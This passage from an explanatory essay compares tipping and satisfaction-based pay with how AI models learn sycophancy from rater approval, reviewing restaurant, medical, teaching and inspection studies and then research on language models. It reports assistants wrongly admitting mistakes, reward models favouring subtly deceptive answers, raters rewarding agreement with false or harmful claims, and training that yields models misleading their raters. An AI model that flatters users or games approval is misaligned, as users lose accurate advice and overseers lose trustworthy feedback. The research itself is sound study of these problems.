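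Random error in diners' ratings can't easily explain the result either. It multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of their variation that isn't noise. For a true correlation of .5 to appear as .11, about 95 per cent of the variation in the ratings would have to be noise.

Restaurants' average tips were at most weakly related to their ratings, even though averaging over many diners should reveal a link that individual quirks obscure. Across 59 restaurants in one chain, average tips had a correlation of −.05 with the ratings of mystery shoppers, people paid to pose as customers. Across 96 restaurants in another chain, the correlation with customer satisfaction was .14. A study of 47 waiters and waitresses found a higher correlation, .27, but it relied on their ratings of their own ability.

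Americans might also tip well after poor service because they know servers earn low wages. Lynn cites a survey that tested this explanation with 342 parties at 16 restaurants in Hong Kong. The correlation there was .06, too small to distinguish from zero.

These tests don't rule out one version of the measurement argument. If waiters know that terrible service would cost them the tip, they will seldom provide it, and surveys of ordinary evenings will record few cases of it. Tips could therefore strongly discourage terrible service even though the surveys find only a weak correlation between tips and service quality. But a competent waiter is usually deciding whether to improve service that is already acceptable, and the surveys suggest that he gains little by doing so.

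Some errors would make the link look stronger than it is. Lynn notes that touching customers raises their ratings of the service, so a rating partly reflects how much they like the server. The waiters Sisk and Gallick interviewed gave better service to customers they expected to tip well, which would produce a correlation even if those customers tipped the same amount regardless of the service.

Tips may follow service quality more closely in other settings. Jarrett (2010), in *Why we tip and how to get a bigger tip*, describes a survey of 530 South Africans who had just dealt with a car guard, an unpaid worker who watches parked cars and helps with shopping. People who thought the service was better were more likely to tip and tipped more. Those who used car guards often were no more likely to tip, so there was little sign that people tipped to secure good service next time.

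### How the server's race and sex affect tips

Banks and colleagues also found that customers tended to tip servers from racial minorities less than White servers, and female servers more than male servers. The gaps, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), were .17 for race and .15 for sex. With a *d* of .17, a randomly picked White server would get a higher tip than a randomly picked minority server about 55 per cent of the time.

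These gaps are small, but so is the effect of service. With equal numbers of White and minority servers, a *d* of .17 corresponds to a correlation of about .08, more than half the .15 correlation for service quality. Some of the gap could come from differences in where people work, but to the extent that it comes from customers' prejudice, an owner who based promotions on tips would pass that prejudice on. Lynn advises managers not to use tips to measure servers' performance, but for a different reason, which is that tips are only weakly related to service.

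Customers may also respond differently to the same gesture from a man and a woman. In one experiment in Lynn's review, drawing a happy face on the bill raised a waitress's average tip from 28 to 33 per cent, while a waiter's went from 21 to 18 per cent.

### Small gestures that raise tips

Lynn's review also lists experiments in which servers did something specific for some customers and not for others. Several of the gestures took seconds.

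| What the server did | Average tip without it | Average tip with it |
|---|---|---|
| Thanked the customer by name | 14% | 15.4% |
| Wrote "Thank You" on the bill | 16% | 18% |
| Gave each diner a chocolate, then offered another | 19% | 23% |
| Touched the customer briefly | 12% | 17% |
| Gave her own name on greeting the table | 15% | 23% |

Writing "Thank You" raised tips about as much as improving the service from average or above average to excellent. Lynn argues that small gains matter more when they come from gestures like this, because a server can easily perform them and know they were done, while improving service is harder and may not succeed. The gestures work by making the server seem friendly, putting customers in a good mood or making them feel they owe something. Lynn warns managers not to assume that larger tips mean customers are more satisfied.

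In the illustration, if pleasing diners took half as much effort as service, the waiter would earn 56 per cent of his performance-related tips by pleasing them, up from 39 per cent, even if diners valued pleasing and service the same as before.

### Compliments and imitation

John Seiter, a communication researcher at Utah State University, tested compliments on parties of two. After the first order the server said "You made a good choice!" and after the second "You did good too!" Other parties received the same service without the compliments. The psychology blog post *6 simple ways to get more tips as a server*, from Generally Thinking, reports average tips of 19 per cent with the compliments and 16 per cent without. The server praised the choice whatever the diners ordered, so they learned nothing about the food from the compliment.

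Compliments also raised tips in hair salons. In *The Effect of Compliments on Tipping Behavior in Hair Styling Salons*, Seiter and Dutson (2007) had two stylists compliment some of their 115 customers. With compliments, the average tip rose from around $9 to over $12, according to Changing Minds' *Compliment them*.

In *The Effect of Generalized Compliments, Sex of Server, and Size of Dining* (Seiter and Weger, 2010), two waiters and two waitresses served 360 parties and complimented some of them on their orders. Complimented parties tipped more overall, but the difference shrank as party size increased. Jarrett reports that compliments helped with two or three diners, made no difference with four and reduced tips in larger parties. Complimenting each person in a large party on their choice makes the flattery obvious.

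Compliments raised tips modestly overall. Jarrett puts the gain at about 3 per cent, and SciTechDaily's *12 Scientifically Tested Ways to Earn More Tips* (2022) puts it at about 2 per cent of the bill. The researchers estimated that compliments could add $1 to $5 to a server's earnings per shift. One of the four servers earned less when she gave compliments, and the researchers suspected that she had sounded insincere.

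Imitation seems to raise tips even without praise. In *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren, 2003), a Dutch waitress repeated some customers' orders word for word and answered others with a cheerful phrase such as "Coming right up!" Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003) reports that repeating the order almost doubled the average tip, to nearly three guilders. According to SciTechDaily, 78 per cent of the customers whose orders she repeated left a tip, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In a second experiment, imitation raised tips above a baseline recorded beforehand, so the gain didn't come only from customers disliking the cheerful phrase.

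Repeating an order also helps the waitress get it right, so diners might have been rewarding her care. A later study by van Baaren tested this by having waitresses paraphrase the order or write it down in front of the customer. Both methods showed that the waitress had taken in the order, but exact repetition still earned more in tips. Dutch restaurants include a service charge in the bill, so an extra tip is a better sign of how pleased the customer was than in the United States.

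Later findings on imitation are mixed. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* describes another restaurant experiment, in which a waitress who mimicked customers even once earned larger tips. But in *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, a laboratory study of 180 women, Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues (2023) found that empathetic participants felt closer to their partner and behaved more generously, while being mimicked had neither effect.

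### Agreeing with the diner

The closest restaurant parallel to AI sycophancy is a field experiment in which servers earned more by agreeing with diners. In *Waiter, there's a fly in my soup!*, Seiter and Weger (2023) compared ordinary service with four kinds of ingratiation: humour, compliments, simple agreement with a customer's opinion, and exaggerated agreement. Only humour and simple agreement led to significantly higher tip percentages than ordinary service. Humour also earned more than compliments or exaggerated agreement, but not significantly more than simple agreement.

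These results don't prove that simple agreement earns better tips than exaggerated agreement. Only simple agreement beat ordinary service by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between the two kinds of agreement could still be small. The comparison with humour gives some further evidence that simple agreement does better, since humour clearly outperformed only exaggerated agreement.

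The result for compliments conflicts with the earlier experiments. Chance may explain the conflict, because a gain of two or three percentage points is easy to miss when a study divides its customers among five conditions. Customers may also discount praise from someone hoping for a tip. Agreement is harder to recognise as flattery, since the server might really agree. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* notes a similar limit in offices, where excessive ingratiation can make it harder for newcomers to fit in.

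If exaggeration does put diners off, the illustration needs a change. It assumed that every extra unit of pleasing adds the same amount, *b*, to the tip. Suppose instead that the gains shrink and eventually turn into losses, so that the diner tips

*t(s + bp − cp²/2)*

where *c* is how quickly the diner tires of being pleased. The waiter's best choice of service is still *s = t*, but his best amount of pleasing becomes

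*p = tb / (1 + tc)*

*p* never exceeds *b/c*, the point beyond which more pleasing reduces the tip, however large *t* becomes. With *b* and *c* both at 0.8, raising *t* from 1 to 4 quadruples service but raises pleasing only from 0.44 to 0.76, so stronger incentives shift the mixture towards service. This protection depends on diners noticing the exaggeration, so it doesn't discourage agreement that sounds natural.

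Agreement in a restaurant is often harmless. If a diner says he prefers quiet restaurants and the waitress says she does too, he is no worse informed about anything that matters, so her reply would not count as sycophancy under Li and colleagues' test. The experiment shows that people pay for agreement, but not whether they would pay for agreement that misled them.

In an experiment by Bruce Rind and David Strohmetz, which Lynn also describes, a waitress at an Italian restaurant in New Jersey wrote on some bills that the next day's weather was supposed to be really good. Her average tip was 22.2 per cent on those bills and 18.7 per cent on bills with no forecast. Forecasting bad weather brought smaller tips than writing nothing, according to SciTechDaily. The diners had to tip before they could find out whether the forecast was right, so they were rewarding good news whether or not it was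 true. Lynn tells managers not to encourage servers to lie and suggests mentioning good weather only when the real forecast is favourable. A waitress who followed that advice would give up the extra tips whenever the forecast was bad.

### How reliable the experiments are

Field experiments measure what customers do with their own money. Weger, a former server, says in the Nicholson School of Communication and Media's *Dr. Harry Weger's Customer Service Tips* that the "results are real and not just marks on a survey".

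However, many of the experiments used very few servers. The hair salon study had two stylists, and van Baaren's first experiment had one waitress, although ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported 59 waitstaff. A result from one waitress may depend on her manner. The servers also knew which customers they were supposed to please. A waitress who has just complimented a customer may smile more for the rest of the meal, and the higher tip would then reflect the smile as well as the compliment.

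Journals may also have published only the successes. In 2018 Lynn applied two statistical tests to the published techniques for raising tips, in a paper that appears in his *Tipping Bibliography*. The first, a p-curve, shows how far the significant results fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If a technique works, results well below the threshold should be more common than results just under it. If researchers have picked out chance findings, the results should be spread evenly or bunch near the threshold.

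The second test, the R-index, compares the studies' success rate with their statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The index is the typical power minus the amount by which the success rate exceeds it. If every study succeeded when typical power was only 60 per cent, the excess would be 40 points and the index 20 per cent, a sign that failed studies are missing. In *The Science Behind Gratuities*, a Modern Restaurant Management interview about his more recent book, Lynn says he wants workers to learn "specific, concrete techniques" for earning more, so he evidently still believes that some of them work.

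Neither test would show that a waitress had smiled more at the customers she complimented. They also can't show how large an effect really is, which matters because small published experiments tend to exaggerate effects. The smallest percentage increase in Lynn's 2003 list, 10 per cent for using customers' names, comes from *Tipping tips*, a master's thesis by Karen Rodrigue that analysed 7,787 lunch and dinner orders. The compliment experiments in restaurants and salons involved a few hundred parties or fewer. One comparison between different techniques can't establish a general pattern, but it is a reason to expect gains closer to 10 per cent than to the doubling that van Baaren reported.

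### Whether servers flatter without being told to

In all these experiments, researchers decided which customers the servers would flatter. The results therefore help estimate *b*, the reward for pleasing customers, but not *p*, how much servers try to please customers when left alone. A waiter may not know that agreeing with customers raises tips, or may dislike doing it.

Many servers had apparently not been using the techniques. When Lynn published seven of them in 1996, trade journals summarised the article, restaurant associations invited him to speak, and an American Express newsletter received hundreds of requests for copies. Restaurants would have had little use for the advice if their staff already followed it. Diners had presumably been rewarding these gestures for years before anyone tested them, but tips vary so much for other reasons that servers would find the effect hard to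 notice at work.

Videbeck describes a sorting effect in which people who earn poor tips leave the job. This could still make ingratiation more common, even if no waiter sets out to flatter. In Lynn's analysis of a survey of 130 servers, those with lower average tip percentages thought about quitting more often (a correlation of −.24).

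## How workers behave when customer satisfaction affects their pay

Some servers flatter customers on their own initiative. Norris, Taylor and Taylor (2023), in *Just the tip*, interviewed 20 people who had recently worked for tips in American casual restaurants. One server said she always tries to compliment customers on something to break the ice. Many described the job as a performance they could drop only with regulars.

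They also worked hard at the service itself. Seventeen of the 20 said speed, accuracy and attentiveness affected their tips, and 17 mentioned building a connection with the customer. One server watched the kitchen window for special orders and checked each plate before taking it out. Nearly all said they could read customers, so they might leave a quiet table alone and chat with the next one.

Some servers gave away the restaurant's food to protect their tips. After a mistake with an order, they brought the table fries or soup without permission, knowing that the company considered this theft and could fire them for it. Others asked a manager to provide a free dessert or reduce the bill. The diners had a real grievance, so the restaurant may have benefited from some of these gifts.

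All 20 workers interviewed wanted to keep tipping, although 18 named irregular income as their greatest frustration. They believed their performance controlled what they earned, but surveys of diners have found only a weak link between service and tips. The interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, because the researchers started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others.

### Giving away the employer's goods

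Marketing researchers call it sweethearting when staff give customers free or discounted goods without permission. *Service Sweethearting* (Brady, Voorhees and Brusco, 2012) surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers. According to Michigan State University, where Voorhees worked, 67 per cent of respondents admitted to sweethearting in the previous two months. This was not a national sample, although the university's press release applied the figure to "the nation's service employees".

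Many of the employees said they hoped for better tips, and others expected a similar favour at the customer's workplace. Many recipients were friends of the employee, so some of the gifts were probably motivated more by friendship than by pay. Voorhees was also surprised to find the practice in retail and even in insurance claims handling, where tips are rare.

Brady and colleagues found that features of the job, social ties, pay and personality all helped to predict which employees gave things away. Voorhees recommended that employers screen applicants for their appetite for risk, their ethics and their need for social acceptance. The link to social acceptance suggests that some employees give things away to be liked, even when they expect nothing in return.

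A manager might miss the problem because sweethearting raised the scores customers gave the firm for satisfaction, loyalty and word of mouth by as much as 9 per cent. At that upper limit, a firm that deserved 4.0 out of 5 would score almost 4.4, and a manager who based rewards on scores would be rewarding employees for the giveaways.

The firm gets little lasting benefit from the higher scores. Brady and colleagues found that customers' satisfaction with the individual employee accounted for the whole effect, so customers felt goodwill toward a worker the firm would rather not employ. Their data can't fully establish cause and effect, because employees may choose to give free goods to customers who already like them, which would make the gifts look more effective than they are.

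Michigan State University estimated that employee theft in the United States costs about $200 billion a year, and that sweethearting accounts for 40 per cent of it. That would be $80 billion, but the total can only be a rough guess because employees hide theft from their employers.

### Dependence on tips and harassment

Pleasing customers can also harm workers. All the women and two of the men whom Norris and colleagues interviewed said they had experienced sexual harassment at work. In *A perfect storm*, Kundro, Burke and colleagues asked whether workers' dependence on tips makes customers more likely to harass them.

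*‘Service with a smile’ plus tipping leads to sexual harassment* (Roddel, 2021) describes a study that began with a survey of 92 full-time workers who regularly received tips. More than 66 per cent had experienced some form of sexual harassment in the previous six months. Workers who depended more on tips reported more harassment, but only if their employers also required them to be friendly at all times. These workers felt that customers had power over them.

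The second study, described in Penn State's *When tipping and smiling are both expected at work*, was an experiment with 229 men. Each man went through a simulated restaurant visit in which the waitress was either friendly or neutral, and did or didn't depend on tips. The men then reported how much power they would feel and whether they would harass her. The results were again worst when the waitress was both friendly and dependent on tips. Alicia Grandey, one of the researchers, suggests that customers take the smile as a sign of deference and expect the worker not to resist or report them.

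The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey because it used random assignment, but the men were describing what they would do in an imaginary restaurant. Both studies measured how often customers harass workers, or say they would. Workers who need the tip may well be slower to object, but neither study tested this directly.

Kundro argues that employers could break the link by removing either workers' dependence on tips or the demand that they constantly smile. Grandey thinks a living wage might be enough, even if tipping continues. These changes would make it easier for workers to displease customers who behave badly.

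### What happens when a business stops tipping

Tipping could improve service at every table even if the size of tips varies only weakly with service quality. Testing this requires comparing businesses with and without tipping.

Kwortnik, Lynn and Ross (2009), in *Buyer Monitoring*, made such comparisons for cruises and restaurants and found that voluntary tipping improved workers' motivation and behaviour, as well as customers' impressions of the service. *Buyer Monitoring Cross-Culturally* (2018) reports a test of these findings in ten countries. The test only partly reproduced them in the United States, and they did not hold worldwide. Tipping influenced service more in Western countries than in Eastern ones.

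The American chain Joe's Crab Shack replaced tips with higher menu prices at 18 restaurants, then brought tips back at 14 of them six months later. *The Effects of Tipping on Consumers' Satisfaction with Restaurants* (Lynn, 2018) compared online reviews under the two systems. Ratings were about a third of a point higher, on a five-point scale, when the restaurants allowed tipping.

In TIME's *How the War on Tipping Is Bad for Customers* (2017), Lynn describes a second study, which covered 31 independent restaurants. Ratings fell by about a quarter of a point where owners introduced automatic service charges, but by only a tenth of a point where they raised menu prices instead. Ratings fell more at cheaper restaurants.

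Royal Caribbean, a cruise line, abandoned tipping in March 2013. Lynn and Kwortnik (2020), in *Tipping policy effects on customer satisfaction*, found no reliable change in passengers' ratings of the cruise or its staff. This contradicted earlier research, including some of their own on cruises. The falls in ratings seen elsewhere may therefore depend on customers being used to tipping.

Ratings can also fall when service stays the same. In *The Role of Blocked Gratitude in Non-Voluntary Tipping*, Karabas and Joireman (2020) asked 200 people to imagine a restaurant meal. In one version the soup was good, and in the other a rude server brought the wrong soup and was slow to replace it. Half the participants then read that the restaurant had added a tip automatically.

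The researchers expected the automatic tip to annoy people mainly after bad service, when they would want to punish the server. But it reduced their wish to return at least as much after good service as after bad service. A second experiment suggested this was because customers disliked losing the chance to reward good service. In a separate survey, 188 people favoured voluntary tips most, then tips built into menu prices, then automatic tips. Ratings at Lynn's independent restaurants followed the same order.

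Lower ratings after the end of tipping are therefore weak evidence that service became worse. Diners may have resented the prices or missed tipping. Waiters may also have stopped giving away drinks, which would have made diners less satisfied but saved the owner money. Online reviews can't show which of these explanations is right.

A restaurant owner who removes tips still has to keep his customers. The New York restaurateur Danny Meyer began removing tips in 2015 and told Freakonomics Radio that he never wanted staff who were nice only because they expected a reward. Tufts Now (2024) reports that he and other prominent restaurateurs lost business when customers complained about the higher prices.

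Uber made the opposite change in 2017 by adding tips to its app. John List, then its chief economist, and three other economists studied more than 40 million observations. Riders tipped on about 15 or 16 per cent of trips, and differences between riders affected tipping roughly three times as much as differences between drivers. But drivers with a five-star rating received tips almost 50 per cent more often than those rated 4.75, and drivers who braked or accelerated sharply received fewer tips.

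Average earnings did not rise, because the prospect of tips led more drivers to work, and for more hours, which reduced what each earned from fares. Tips can therefore reward careful driving without raising drivers' average pay. The figures Freakonomics Radio reported don't show whether drivers became more careful after tipping began.

### When the customer can't judge the work

The buyer of a credence good may never find out whether it was what he needed, whereas a diner who receives the wrong soup knows immediately. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) and gave the removal of an appendix as an example. The patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't tell whether he needed the operation.

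A small change to the restaurant illustration shows why this matters. Suppose the customer notices only a fraction *q* of the service. The tip becomes

*t(qs + bp)*

and the worker now chooses *s = tq* and *p = tb*. If *q* is a quarter and *b* is still 0.8, pleasing brings in 91 per cent of the worker's performance-related income, up from 39 per cent. The owner with cheap wine, who used to gain 0.6*t*, now loses 0.15*t*. The customer has not become any fonder of flattery. He has only become worse at noticing good work.

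Doctors, university teachers and vehicle inspectors do work that the people they serve may misjudge. These workers rarely depend on tips, but customer satisfaction can affect their bonuses, their promotion or how many customers return.

### Doctors and satisfied patients

Fenton and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed 51,946 American adults who had taken part in a national health survey. They compared the quarter of patients most satisfied with their doctors with the least satisfied quarter. After adjusting for health, income and other differences, they found that the most satisfied patients spent about 9 per cent more on care and had a 26 per cent higher risk of death.

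The study shows that high satisfaction can coexist with poor outcomes, but not that doctors' efforts to please patients caused the deaths. Very ill people may see their doctors more often and come to value them more, and a survey can't capture every difference in health. The study also didn't record whether any doctor's pay depended on satisfaction.

Antibiotics are a more specific case because they don't help with the viral infections that cause most coughs and colds. Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections, after which patients could rate the doctor. Doctors got five stars from 90.9 per cent of patients who were prescribed an antibiotic, 86 per cent of those prescribed something else and 72.5 per cent of those prescribed nothing.

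Patients who got antibiotics may have differed from the rest, for instance by having symptoms that justified the drugs. If the prescriptions explain the gap in ratings, a doctor who cares about ratings has a reason to prescribe something. Another kind of prescription closes almost three-quarters of the gap, so patients may mostly want a sign that the doctor took them seriously.

Almost half of the 155 doctors surveyed by Zgierska and colleagues (2014) thought that pressure for better satisfaction scores encouraged inappropriate care, including unnecessary antibiotics and opioids. Doctors who resented the scores may have been more likely to reply, and nobody checked the doctors' opinions against the care patients received.

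### Teachers and student evaluations

The US Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to test student evaluations because it assigns students to professors at random. Students in the same core course have the same syllabus and exams, and they must later take more advanced courses in the subject. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students to compare how each professor's students did in the first course and in the later ones.

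A professor one standard deviation better at raising scores in the current course improved students' scores in that course by about 0.05 standard deviations. These professors received better evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in the advanced courses. Students of more experienced professors did worse at first and better later. One explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that became useful only later.

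Carrell and West did not observe the teaching, so this explanation is an inference. The pattern was clearest in mathematics and science, and a military academy with compulsory courses is not a typical university. More important for the waiter problem, the study did not compare teaching with and without evaluations. It shows that evaluations can favour the wrong teachers, but not that professors changed their teaching to get better evaluations.

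*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) reports a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse evaluations. Evaluations matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with many highly able students, which suggests that *q* depends partly on the evaluator's ability.

### Vehicle inspectors and their customers

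In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet exhaust emissions limits. The garage is supposed to enforce the law, but the driver chooses the garage and usually wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

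The state capped the price of a test, so garages could not easily compete by charging less, but they could compete by being lenient. Hubbard (2002) had earlier found that drivers in California were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

The main weakness of the New York study is that the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not observe cheating directly. Garages with high pass rates may be in areas where people maintain their cars better, and adjusting for the age and type of car may not remove every such difference. However, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) found that inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates to each one, which is hard to explain by the inspectors' skill or character alone.

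Of the three professions, inspectors provide the best evidence that workers change their behaviour to suit customers. They are also the least typical case of a credence good, because a driver may not know whether the test was accurate but can see that he passed, which is what he wanted. The harm from a wrong pass falls on people who breathe the exhaust, much as the restaurant owner pays for the wine.

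### Whether an AI adviser is more like a doctor than a waiter

| Worker | What the customer notices | What the customer may miss | Who pays for too much pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | Speed, friendliness, extra wine | The cost of the wine | Mainly the owner |
| Doctor | Attention, a prescription | Whether the treatment was needed | Patient and insurer |
| Teacher | Clear lessons, a good grade | Whether the learning lasts | Student |
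| Vehicle inspector | A pass | Whether the test was accurate | The public |
| AI adviser | Tone, agreement, apparent expertise | Whether the advice is right | Mainly the user |

A chatbot resembles a waiter when the user can easily check the answer, as with a recipe converted to metric units. It is more like a doctor or teacher when the user asks whether a mole looks dangerous or a contract is safe to sign, because the user can't easily judge the answer. In those cases, satisfaction can probably differ from quality by more than the restaurant evidence suggests.

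The comparison with inspectors fits fewer conversations. A driver whose car pollutes too much wants the inspector to pass it anyway, but most people who ask about a mole want the truth, even if they hope for good news. A user is more like the driver if he wants a chatbot to endorse a grievance so he can show the answer to his wife, or if he tries several chatbots until one agrees with him.

Waiters are a better comparison for AI models than doctors or teachers in one respect, because tips reward them directly for each customer's satisfaction, as training rewards a model for approval. The studies of doctors and teachers mostly compare ratings with results and don't examine pay. They support the prediction that evaluators will reward the wrong things when they can't judge the work, but they are much weaker evidence of how strongly a worker or a model will respond to those rewards. Some training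 experiments, however, have produced models that mislead their raters.

Carrell and West could detect the harm only because the academy recorded how students did in their next course. A developer who collects only a rating at the end of a conversation is like a university that reads its student evaluations but never looks at later grades. To find out whether the advice was good, the developer would need to know what happened to the mole or the contract.

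## Whether people who rate AI answers prefer agreement

A waiter gains nothing by flattering diners who would tip the same anyway. Similarly, training on approval can teach a model to flatter only if evaluators reward flattery. AI developers record evaluators' choices, so researchers can check whether evaluators tend to prefer the more agreeable answer.

### What predicts a rater's choice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user doubted its answer. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, to see whether the feedback could be partly responsible.

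They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 qualities. It judged which answer was more truthful, which was funnier, which agreed better with the user's beliefs and so on, and it could also call a tie. Each quality became a label *φ*, equal to +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 for a tie. The researchers then estimated a weight *α* for each quality, using the formula

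*P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))*

This is the usual formula for reward models, except that a weighted checklist replaces the score. On choices held back for testing, the checklist predicted the preferred answer 71.3 per cent of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters was right about 72 per cent of the time, so the 23 labels predicted raters' choices almost as well.

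Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single quality changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for instance from 50 to 56 per cent.

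The result for matching beliefs adds the effects of two labels, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user implied, because the analysis could not separate them reliably. It therefore ranks high partly because it counts two labels and is compared with results that count one. The labels also cover preferences, so a short answer to someone who asked for brevity could count as a match.

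Separating agreement from truthfulness is harder, because the two coincide whenever the user is right. The analysis controls for truthfulness but relies on GPT-4 to judge it. If GPT-4 failed to recognize some true answers, raters' preference for truth could look like a preference for agreement.

### When the false answer is well written

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when the user is definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they prepared a bare denial ("I don't think that's right"), a paragraph explaining the mistake and a paragraph defending it. To make the defence convincing, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

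The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph higher than the bare denial for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. This may mostly reflect a preference for full explanations over one-line dismissals. Comparing the false paragraph with the correcting paragraph is fairer, and the correction usually scored higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the false paragraph scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

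Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of paragraphs without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This shows that people can't always distinguish a sound argument from a deceptive one, which is the problem with credence goods. It doesn't show that they reward answers for flattering them, because none of the crowdworkers was the user who had stated the misconception. But a preference for the deceptive answer affects a reward model in the same way whether the rater was fooled or flattered.

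The Claude 2 reward model favoured some kinds of sycophancy but not others. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers, having more answers to choose from made the selected answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it also made feedback on an argument depend more on whether the user liked the argument. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same reward model picked less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones, but by default it gave truthfulness too little weight.

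### Separating deserved agreement from sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader, which judges the user's claims as well as the answers, to samples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They graded the 41,783 examples in which the user had made at least one claim. Community Alignment, which comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), records which of four answers people in five countries chose. The researchers turned each choice into three pairs, each containing the chosen answer and one of the others.

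| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The result went in the same direction when two other AI models did the grading, with margins of 7 to 10 points in the first two datasets and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the answers tied, for only 54 to 61 per cent of pairs. Random grading errors would tend to make the margins look smaller than they are.

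Much of the agreement was deserved. When the user's factual claim was valid, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, so a model trained on those choices would partly be learning to confirm true statements. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset full of valid claims rewards agreement for the right reason, a model trained on it may still learn that agreement in general is rewarded.

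The grader also flagged answers that agreed with claims they should have corrected. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer did this in 8.8 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4 per cent. The difference was similar in Chatbot Arena (10.9 against 8.8 per cent) and almost zero in Community Alignment (6.6 against 6.5 per cent).

Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, this tendency was 4.1 points, about twice as large as the tendency to prefer inappropriate agreement. Teaching a model not to contradict people who are right is useful, but the model may learn to contradict people less often even when they are wrong.

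### Where raters reward undeserved agreement

The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims. The more agreeable answer had a margin of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One moral question that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to check their grader involves a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. A sycophantic answer backs the plan, while a good one sympathises but points out that the reviews would be fake.

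Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, the opposite of what would be expected if they preferred accuracy. The Community Alignment figure is too close to zero to show that its annotators preferred answers that corrected users. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category with only about that many, chance could move the margin by ten points either way. The difference of almost 26 points between the two datasets is less likely to be due to chance.

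Community Alignment's annotators did not always resist agreement. The Americans favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user had made a false factual claim, but favoured the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points when the user had made a debatable claim about themselves.

The margin also varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the claim was valid and the user seemed to want validation, but −3.5 when the claim was invalid and the user had invited criticism. As the potential harm from a wrong answer went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

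### Whether a small bias is enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results "weaken the simple causal story" in which models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. They think raters favor agreement only under certain mixtures of claims, users and instructions to raters. They also examined AI judges' grading criteria and the user profiles that some assistants receive as possible sources of sycophancy.

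Optimisation can still turn a small bias in the rewards into a large change in behaviour. The two-point gaps also understate the bias for training purposes, because the only pairs that matter here are those in which one answer agreed inappropriately and the other did not. About 15 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs were of this kind. In these pairs, people chose the inappropriately agreeable answer about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment.

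If the 58 per cent preference applied equally to every prompt, the formula from Shapira and colleagues would predict a rise in agreement with false beliefs from 30 to about 60 per cent at *β* = 4. But raters' preferences vary by topic, so training on Chatbot Arena might produce a model that supports users' moral grievances but corrects their arithmetic.

The 58 per cent figure also doesn't prove that agreement caused the choices. Two different models usually write the competing answers in Chatbot Arena, and the model that writes better may also be the more agreeable one. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for qualities such as good writing, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether the user's belief was correct, but neither study did both. An analysis that did would give a better estimate of how much raters reward sycophancy itself.

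Neither dataset study compared models trained on different sets of raters' choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers check the mix of valid and invalid claims in their data and give less weight to the parts that reward agreement where users need correction.

### Whether people are more biased when they rate answers to their own requests

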